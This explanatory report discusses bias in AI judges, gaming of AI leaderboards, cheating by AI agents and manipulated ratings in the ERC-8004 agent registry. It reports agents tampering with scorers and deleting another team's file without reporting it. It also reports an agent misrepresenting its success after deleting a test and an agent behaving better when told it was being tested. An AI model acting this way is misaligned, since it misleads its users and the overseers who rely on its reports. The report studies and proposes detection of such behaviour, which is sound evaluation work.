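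That measure mostly reflected the quality of the answers, because Qwen wrote the strongest ones and Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, wrote the weakest. The Qwen judge looked biased because it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge looked fair because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%.

Comparing different judges' support for the same family corrects for this. Judges from the other families gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's 42.1%. Both families got 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the others. Across all four families, the advantage averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

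Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict, word by word, text from their own model family. Controlling for this predictability reduced the judges' estimated preference for their own family by 61%, which suggests that familiarity plays a part but doesn't prove that it causes the preference. Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't reduce the preference. But the judges were fairly weak, and matched the human verdict on only 57% of the pairs where two people agreed.

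Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. Three models answered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each question, the researchers measured how far a judge's score for an answer differed from the judge's average for all three. They subtracted the same figure for human raters, then the average for judges from other families. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations, no more than chance would produce.

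Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Mukherjee and colleagues had judges score each answer alone, whereas Awuni and colleagues had them choose between two. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in scoring, perhaps because the judge compares its own work directly with another model's. The studies also differ in their languages, models and use of human scores. The judges' scores for the health answers correlated only weakly with human scores, at about 0.09 on average, and such noisy scores could hide a small preference.

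Other evidence is also mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with a panel of three judges, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient toward models from their own families. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges. An evaluator therefore has to test its judge for this bias on the task in question.

### Why a panel may add little

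The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different makers, which helps less the more errors the judges share. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 for exactly two). If their errors are identical, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are on outputs that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

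Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

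A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model as right 67% of the time. The pattern also held across model families, so a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent.

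Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine AI judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be worth about 1.7.

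The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel. A panel is a reasonable choice for an evaluator that doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires human labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together, so agreement within the panel is weaker evidence than it seems.

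Choosing one judge from each family didn't help. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. Some shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed about, but Kohli found a similar number of effective votes on RewardBench, where the correct answers were fixed.

Mukherjee and colleagues found the same problem when AI judges rated whether answers in Indian languages read naturally. The judges agreed with each other about as much as people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but agreed less with people (0.207). Averaging more judges brought the score closer to the judges' shared view, which differed from people's. Using a different kind of AI system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors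 of Jev, a decision model that marks work against a rubric.

### What to disclose and exclude

An evaluator should name the model and version behind each judge and the model behind each rated service. The service's model is harder to identify because many companies build their products on another company's model without telling customers. The evaluator can ask the vendor, and should publish "unknown" if it gets no answer.

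A judge should not take part in any comparison that includes its own model or another from the same maker. If judges score each service separately, the evaluator has to drop that judge's scores for every service being compared, not just the related one. Suppose two equally good services each get 8, 8 and 6 from three judges, and the judge that gave the 6s uses the same model as one of the services. Removing the 6 from that service alone raises its average from 7.3 to 8, which gives it an unfair advantage over the other, whose average stays at 7.3.

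When every capable judge is related to a service under test, a balanced panel is better than a single judge, but it can still disadvantage companies that have no judge on it. GDPval-AA's panel includes an Anthropic model but none from Meta. If family preference in that panel were as large as the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found in older models, one related judge in three would give the related model an advantage of roughly 15 rating points in a close contest, which is more than the nine points by which Claude Opus 5.5 led Meta's Muse Wonder Full. There is no direct evidence that the panel has this bias, but publishing each judge's results separately would let readers check.

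The evaluator should also publish the ranking with and without related judges. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. If removing a judge changes the order of two services, a buyer should treat them as tied until people have checked the disputed outputs. Kohli recommends also reporting the number of effective votes, and treating results with caution when it is below half the number of judges.

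Some human review is still necessary because excluding judges from rating their own model's answers doesn't deal with errors that unrelated models share. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* suggests focusing that review on tasks the judge's own model gets wrong, where harmful self-preference is most likely. A medical evaluator could have the judge answer the questions first, then ask physicians to review the ones it gets wrong. Physicians would also need to review a random sample of the rest so that the evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong overall.

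## Raising a leaderboard score without improving the service

A high place on a public leaderboard brings customers, so companies have reason to raise their scores even without improving the service. Apart from fake reviews and inflated product descriptions, there are at least four ways to do this. A company can test many versions and publish the best result, tune its answers to what the judge rates highly, or write output aimed at the judge itself. Its agent can also cheat on the test task, with or without the company's knowledge.

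### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By May 2025 its operator, LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

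Picking the best of several scores raises the result even when all the versions are equally good. Each score includes some luck, which depends on the questions and voters a version happens to get, and the top score usually belongs to a lucky version. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the average gain is

gain = standard error × m(n),

where m(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten versions m is 1.54, so a standard error of 3 points gives a gain of about 4.6 points.

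| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Average gain, standard error of 3 points | 0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

Chatbot Arena relies on human votes, but the same arithmetic applies to any noisy rater, including an AI judge. On a 50-task test like G2's, where the standard error is about 5.7 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions could gain up to 8.8 points by chance. The gain would be smaller if all ten were tested on the same tasks, because some of their random error would be the same.

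Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. That is true, since each score has a margin of about 21 points, but a company free to choose would still publish the higher score.

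The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The formula supports LMArena on gains from luck. With 3,000 votes in close contests, a rating has a standard error of around 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points by chance. A 100-point gain from ten versions would need a spread of 65 points, far more than voting noise can produce. Gains that large are possible only if voters like some versions much better than others.

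In practice, versions differ somewhat in both quality and luck. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 4 points and each score has a standard error of 3. The scores will then have a standard deviation of 5 (√(4² + 3²)), and the best of ten will score about 7.7 points above average. On average, 4.9 of those points are real and 2.8 are luck. LMArena argues that finding the best version is a proper use of a leaderboard. That argument is reasonable for the 4.9 points, but buyers are still misled because the winning score overstates the version's quality by an average of 2.8 points.

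LMArena also points out that the lucky gain shrinks as new votes arrive. But if new votes are simply added to the old ones, a model selected on 3,000 votes will still have 60% of that gain after 2,000 more, or about 7 of LMArena's 11 points. LMArena said it would mark such scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only for companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

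New votes don't help if the company releases a different product from the one it tested. The version of Llama 4 that did so well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released, as the programmer Simon Willison recounted on his blog.

### Fitting the judge's taste

AlpacaEval was a popular leaderboard in 2023 and 2024. Its AI judge compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed reference model's answers, and tended to choose the longer one. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be more concise or more detailed, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on that request.

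They corrected for this with a statistical model of the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = difference between the models + effect of the difference in length + effect of the instruction

Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6%. Some open models that wrote long answers fell in the ranking, while several commercial models that wrote shorter ones rose. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

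Norman and colleagues found that newer judges show little length bias on ordinary answers. But a company can also fit its model to a test by training it on similar questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model several times with the same budget, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions on which an AI judges the answers, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

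LMArena objected that this experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it is not evidence about scores on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the use of an AI judge makes the result more relevant to ratings that come from AI judges. Some of the gain was probably real for the kind of question Arena visitors ask, but a company that wants an AI service for insurance claims would see little of it.

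A company can also design its output to score well with the AI judge rather than to help the customer. In 2024, researchers topped an AI-judged leaderboard with a reply that didn't answer any of the questions, which anyone reading it would have noticed.

### Why a judge can pass an audit and still be gamed

An audit measures a judge's errors on ordinary outputs, but a leaderboard rewards outputs with high scores. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from errors in the output's favour. The judge's errors will therefore favour the winners on average, even if they average zero across all outputs.

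A fresh test removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for every source an answer cites, relevant or not. If ordinary answers cite two to four sources, this changes their relative scores by at most 0.4 points, and an audit could reasonably call the bias negligible. But a service that starts citing 30 sources per answer gains more than 5 points, and it keeps that advantage on every retest with the same judge.

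Before AlpacaEval corrected for answer length, one model's win rate differed by 41 percentage points depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers, even though the leaderboard's ranking had a 0.94 correlation with human votes. That correlation was measured on models as companies happened to build them, so it gave little warning of how reliable the ranking would be once someone built a model to score well on it.

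A company can inflate its score without bad intentions. If it tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for quality, and it may never find out how much each contributed to the score.

### Cheating on the test task

Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, this share ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

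According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

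The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences among them mean little because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average can also hide how an agent's cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A buyer could avoid using the first agent in the scenario where it cheats, but would have to monitor the second in all of them.

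Cheating rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Gray Swan reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A researcher who posts as peralice found rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on a different, unfinished benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The large gaps on Gray Swan's list are probably real, but the exact percentages won't apply to a company's own tasks.

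Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't fully independent of the industry it rates.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raised the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a cheating rate alone doesn't show. Excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. For some models, the original pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating. Because cheating raises some models' scores much more than others', it can easily change a ranking.

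### What each defence stops and what it costs

To counter selective publishing, Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. With the cap alone, the best of three equal versions still gains 2.5 points in the example above, more than half of what the best of ten gains. The cap also fails if a company can enter under several names.

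Publishing every score works better because readers can see the whole spread. A leaderboard could also retest the winning version on new tasks and publish only the second result, which removes the luck and requires only one more test. Developers would lose some freedom to experiment in private. If companies responded by testing less, visitors might also lose the chance to try some models before release, which Willison notes they enjoy.

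Private tasks stop companies from training on the questions and agents from finding the answers online. But outsiders can't check private tasks, and vendors can record the questions their own products receive. Both G2's tasks and Gray Swan's test items have these drawbacks. Vendors can collect more questions by testing more versions. When Cohere went from one version on Chatbot Arena to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

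An evaluator can limit this leakage by replacing the tasks regularly, but writing and checking new ones is expensive when they test professional work. Scores on the new tasks also can't be compared with last quarter's unless the evaluator retests every service.

Style adjustment, such as AlpacaEval's length correction, takes little extra work and can be applied to verdicts the judge has already given. It corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a company could exploit a different one. It can also overcorrect, because some customers need the longer explanation and a length correction may treat part of that extra value as bias. Publishing scores with and without the adjustment would let readers see how much difference it makes.

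Outcome checks, such as looking up whether a refund went through, keep a service from scoring well on its wording alone. They take work to build for each task, and a marketing plan, for example, may have no outcome to check until months later. If the scoring program sits in the same workspace as the task, the agent may be able to change it, so the evaluator should compute the final score with a clean copy kept out of the agent's reach.

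Even a secure outcome check can reward cheating. The agent that deleted another team's file, for example, did free up the space. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to look at how the agent got its result, usually by reading its action log.

AI monitors can do much of this reading. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear-cut cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests caught little more. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to search logs for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases the search tool missed.

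*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) detects cheating without relying on a judge. It plants shortcuts in its tasks, and software records when an agent takes one. This should catch the use of planted shortcuts more dependably than a monitor would, but it can't be expected to catch an agent that cheats in some other way.

Human spot checks can catch almost any kind of gaming, including output aimed at the judge, but finding rare problems requires large samples. If an agent cheats in 2% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random logs has a 36% chance of seeing no cheating (0.98⁵⁰). The reviewer would need to read 149 logs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

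Reviewers also have to check the work itself. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable said its solutions used were different from the ones in its code.

Instructions not to cheat take almost no effort to add, but they don't stop all cheating. In Kouremetis's experiment, increasingly strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and four cheated more in response to warnings. A test with such a warning also shows only how an agent behaves when warned, and customers may not include a warning when they use it.

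That problem is worse if an agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. In one test environment, peralice added a line telling the model it was in a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, announced tests will make some agents look more honest than they are.

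The remedy is to test the live product unannounced, as a mystery shopper would. This also catches a company that submits one version and sells another. The evaluator has to pay for access and set up the product without the vendor's help, so its setup mistakes may lower the service's score. The evaluator usually can't see the vendor's internal records, and an agent that handles refunds or emails may issue real refunds or send real emails during the test.

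Evaluators can review real use instead of staging a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had finished converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. This kind of review requires access to users' sessions, and it can't compare services fairly if their users bring different work. A company piloting two agents side by side can make a fairer comparison, because it can split similar requests between them and read both sets of logs.

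## An open registry where anyone can rate an AI agent

ERC-8004 is a public standard for listing AI agents and recording feedback about them. Its software has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. Unlike G2, Gray Swan and LMArena, ERC-8004 has no operator who can reject a suspicious result or rerun a test.

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can edit or delete an entry. People and software write to it from wallets, accounts that anyone can create without giving a name, and pay a small fee for each entry. The standard is meant to let one company's agent find and hire another's without a central platform.

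### Three registries

A 2025 draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet, a numerical value and up to two short tags that identify what the value measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with details such as the task and proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a record but not erase it, and anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the client received a refund.

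In the deployed version, anyone can rate an agent except its owner or authorised operator. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had required the rated agent to authorise each client's feedback in advance, and the later draft kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, but a bad agent could have refused reviews from clients who were likely to complain and authorised fake clients. Dropping the limit on scores let reviewers record other measurements, such as revenue in dollars, but it also made averages much easier to manipulate.

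The standard leaves it to others to define a good score, check the evidence behind a rating and decide which reviewers to believe.

### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
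| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 74% | 59% | 91% |
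| Records from flagged reviewers | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 16% | 78% | 87% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the count includes every declared service, whether or not it responds. ASPERN, a commercial tracker, contacted 2,579 agent hosts and got an answer from 683. By October 2026, ASPERN had counted 941,317 registrations, and only 22% of them had a readable file.

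Some of the empty registrations have an innocent explanation. An owner may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate wallets. Many others were made from templates. One description of a trading agent is repeated, with small variations, for 49,187 agents, more than a quarter of the total.

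Many empty registrations have ratings, which is harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so reviewers could not use the registry to reach the services they were supposedly rating.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions an agent's average rating must meet before it can guide a decision, and find that the ratings fail all four.

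The ratings have to measure the same thing on the same scale, but reviewers have recorded marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Sorting by tag helps only partly, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. Half of the values tagged "review" on Ethereum were 4 or lower, while a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests a mixture of scales. If one client rated an agent 4 out of 5 and another rated it 86 out of 100, its average would be 45, although both clients were satisfied.

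The score also has to withstand a few hostile ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target t:

new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

An agent with four ratings that average 60 would need a fifth rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 60 = 210 to reach an average of 90. The deployed registry accepts that value because it allows numbers as large as 10³⁸. Having many honest ratings doesn't protect an agent. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

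With scores limited to 100, a fifth rating could raise the first agent's average only from 60 to 68. Raising it to 90 would take 12 perfect ratings, which would cost about three cents in total at the median fee on Base. A limit on scores therefore stops the most extreme attack, but an attacker can cheaply add more fake ratings.

Using the median instead of the average has the same weakness. One absurd value barely moves the median, but it fails once most ratings are fake. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

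Each rating should reflect a real interaction, but almost none of the records include evidence of one. Reviewers may have used an agent and left the evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payments. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the type of payment used by x402, a common system for payments between agents. These reviewers wrote 94.9% of the feedback. They may still have used the agents they rated, because some services are free and a client may pay from a different wallet. But readers can't tell from the ratings which reviewers were real clients.

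The last condition is that manipulating a score should cost more than the manipulator can gain. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent past 90, so the typical cost was one fee, between about a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee there. That ratio somewhat overstates the incentive to cheat, since past income isn't the profit from a fake rating. The market was also small, and most of these agents had little income to protect by manipulating a score. The incentive will grow if agents start handling larger sums.

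### How the study found coordinated reviewers

A new wallet needs some cryptocurrency before it can pay a fee, and the ledger records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original source, even if their wallets were on different blockchains. The flagged reviewers are the 59% to 91% shown in the table.

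Some groups of reviewers very likely coordinated their ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. Those records were about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, and 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never used again.

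But shared funding alone is weaker evidence. Suppose 100 people buy their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, which sends it from one wallet, and each later writes an honest review. The method would link all 100. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, which removes some shared infrastructure, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. An employer, or an app that pays its users' first fees, could create the same false link.

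The method can also miss coordination. A careful operator could fund each wallet from a different source. The method also excludes smart contracts, so it misses groups like the one on Base, which the researchers had to trace separately. The true share of coordinated reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged share.

Coordinated feedback isn't always meant to deceive buyers. A monitoring service, for example, might use many wallets to report whether thousands of agents respond. The flagged feedback's effect on scores is consistent with a mixture of motives. Among agents that also had other feedback, it raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points, lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9, and made almost no difference on Base. Promotion is easiest to suspect on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared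 service, which are the agents a buyer is most likely to consider.

Deleting all flagged feedback would leave 16% to 87% of rated agents with no feedback. Two versions of the paper give slightly different figures for Base (86.8% and 89.4%), but the conclusion is the same. Even if half of the flagged reviewers on Base were honest, a buyer would have no good way to identify them.

In a separate comparison that doesn't depend on how reviewers were funded, Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. The two sets of scores were essentially unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. A weak correlation is expected when nearly every score is high, but a good score on one blockchain is still a poor predictor of the score on the other.

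### The missing validation registry

An evaluator such as G2 could post its results in the validation registry. In the 2025 draft, an agent's owner chooses a validator and supplies the inputs and outputs of a job. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100 and can link to its evidence. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, which would reveal any later change.

Known validators would solve part of the problem with anonymous reviewers, because a buyer could trust a few and ignore the rest. But an owner who chooses the validator can choose a lenient one. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026) describes a version in which anyone can request a check, which would let a buyer or a competitor pick a stricter validator. The choice of validator also matters because "validation" covers very different checks. A cryptographic proof can show that an agent ran the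 program it promised, but not that the program's legal advice was correct.

At the time of their study, Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the live blockchains. Quicknode (2026) listed it in April as pending and running only on test networks. 0G Labs (2026) reports that when the standard's official code repository added the 0G blockchain in June, it included only the identity and reputation registries. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, one developer reported a trial validation request, but on a test network. There is no clear sign that the registry has since gone live, so buyers have had open feedback without the independent checks meant to accompany it.

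### Choosing which reviewers to trust

The standard's 2025 draft warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation. Under its design, other services would rate the reviewers and filter out the bad ones, and there is no claim that a plain average would be reliable. The deployed software requires anyone who asks for an average to list the reviewers to include. In that sense, the study's plain average is the least careful way to read the registry.

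This defence is fair, but it doesn't help someone who needs a rating now. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers didn't yet exist. Buyers can build private lists of trusted reviewers, but those who already know whom to trust have less need for an open registry.

Existing filters deal mostly with the scale of the numbers. The explorer run by Quicknode, a blockchain services company, averages only values with certain tags and drops any outside 0 to 100. That would block the rating of −155,000, but not a thousand fake ratings of 100. The filtering also creates errors. The accepted tags include response time, so if reviewers report that in milliseconds, a slower agent gets a higher score. An agent with no qualifying feedback gets a zero, so it looks like a terrible agent.

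Some evidence suggests that the ratings aren't entirely random. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations after statistical adjustment. But activity is also easy to fake, so this doesn't show that buyers can rely on the scores.

### A separate record for each kind of work

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task. Stronger checks would count for more, so an expert's review would carry more weight than an automated test. Recent results would also count for more than old ones.

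In one AgentReputation example, two agents compete to check financial software that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but its only security experience is ten jobs checked by automated scanners. The second has completed 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, which experts reviewed by hand. A single overall score would favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the debugging jobs and favours the second, which has better evidence of security skill.

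This kind of matching suits buyers better than a single ranking, but it divides the evidence into smaller samples. With 30 audits, the 95% margin of error on an 85% success rate is about 13 points either way. Rated agents on ERC-8004 averaged only two feedback records each on Ethereum and four on Base, too few to divide this way. AgentReputation is also still only a concept. Its open problems, according to Chishti and colleagues, include how to measure the strength of a check and how to treat new agents. They also warn that agents and verifiers could collude, and suggest assigning verifiers at random.

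### Limiting what fake identities can steal

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money fake reviewers can put at risk instead of trying to spot them. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment can go through only along a chain of participants with enough unused trust.

Suppose honest participants have extended two links, each with a $10 limit, to agents that a fraudster controls. The fraudster can create 10,000 more agents and have them all vouch for each other, but every payment from an honest participant to any of these agents must pass through one of those two links, so honest clients can have at most $20 at risk at any one time. A payment reserves part of a link's limit until the client gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees the amount for later payments, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

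A dishonest client could abuse this by leaving bad feedback to use up the trust between honest participants. AgentValve limits the damage by requiring such a client to earn entry through real payments to honest sellers, and by capping the length of each chain. With a limit of four links per chain, each dollar the client pays to honest sellers lets it destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest participants.

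In tests of a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. But approving a typical payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is a lot in a market where the median paid agent had received 70 cents in total. The system also needs some honest participants at the start. All other trust derives from them, so a newcomer needs the trust of an existing participant. The system only limits the loss from a bad agent, and doesn't help a buyer judge which of two honest agents does better work.

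### Proof that the reviewer was a client

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. The optional proof in today's records isn't enough, because the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 records included such proof, and flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of them, the same share as for records without any evidence.

A proper check would confirm that the reviewer's wallet paid the rated agent before the review, and would allow only one rating per payment. This is difficult with current payment systems. Of 669 records on Base with a traceable payment code, 668 led to the same shared escrow account, which holds clients' money until a job is done, so the payments were real but didn't identify the agent that received them. Direct payments are easier to match, except when several agents share a wallet.

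An owner can also fake a verified purchase by paying their own agent from a second wallet, which costs only the transaction fee because the money comes back. Faking purchases costs more on a marketplace that takes a commission. If the commission is 20%, a hundred fake purchases at $5 each cost the owner $100, while a hundred fake ratings on Base today cost about 27 cents. Some owners would still pay the $100, but far fewer would do so for an agent that earns almost nothing. However, requiring such payments would mean that reviews from users of free services no longer count.

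Reviews by AI agents have the same problem. As of October 2026, AI agents on agent.reviews review tools they have used. An agent can keep an exact log of its requests to a tool and the tool's responses, which is better evidence than most human reviewers could offer. But one person can run a thousand agents as easily as a thousand wallets, and an agent's owner could have invented the log unless the tool's provider or a payment record confirms it.

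Having many AI reviewers may help less than expected, even if they are all honest. If their errors were as closely correlated as those of the nine judges in Kohli's study, a thousand reviewers would provide less information than three independent ones. A registry would do better to show each reviewer's underlying model and operator than the total number of reviews.

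## Markets where seller agents write what buyer agents read

Many AI agents choose tools without seeing any rating. A coding or research agent that needs outside data typically reads a list of tools and picks one by its description. The tool's vendor supplies that description and can have an AI agent write it.

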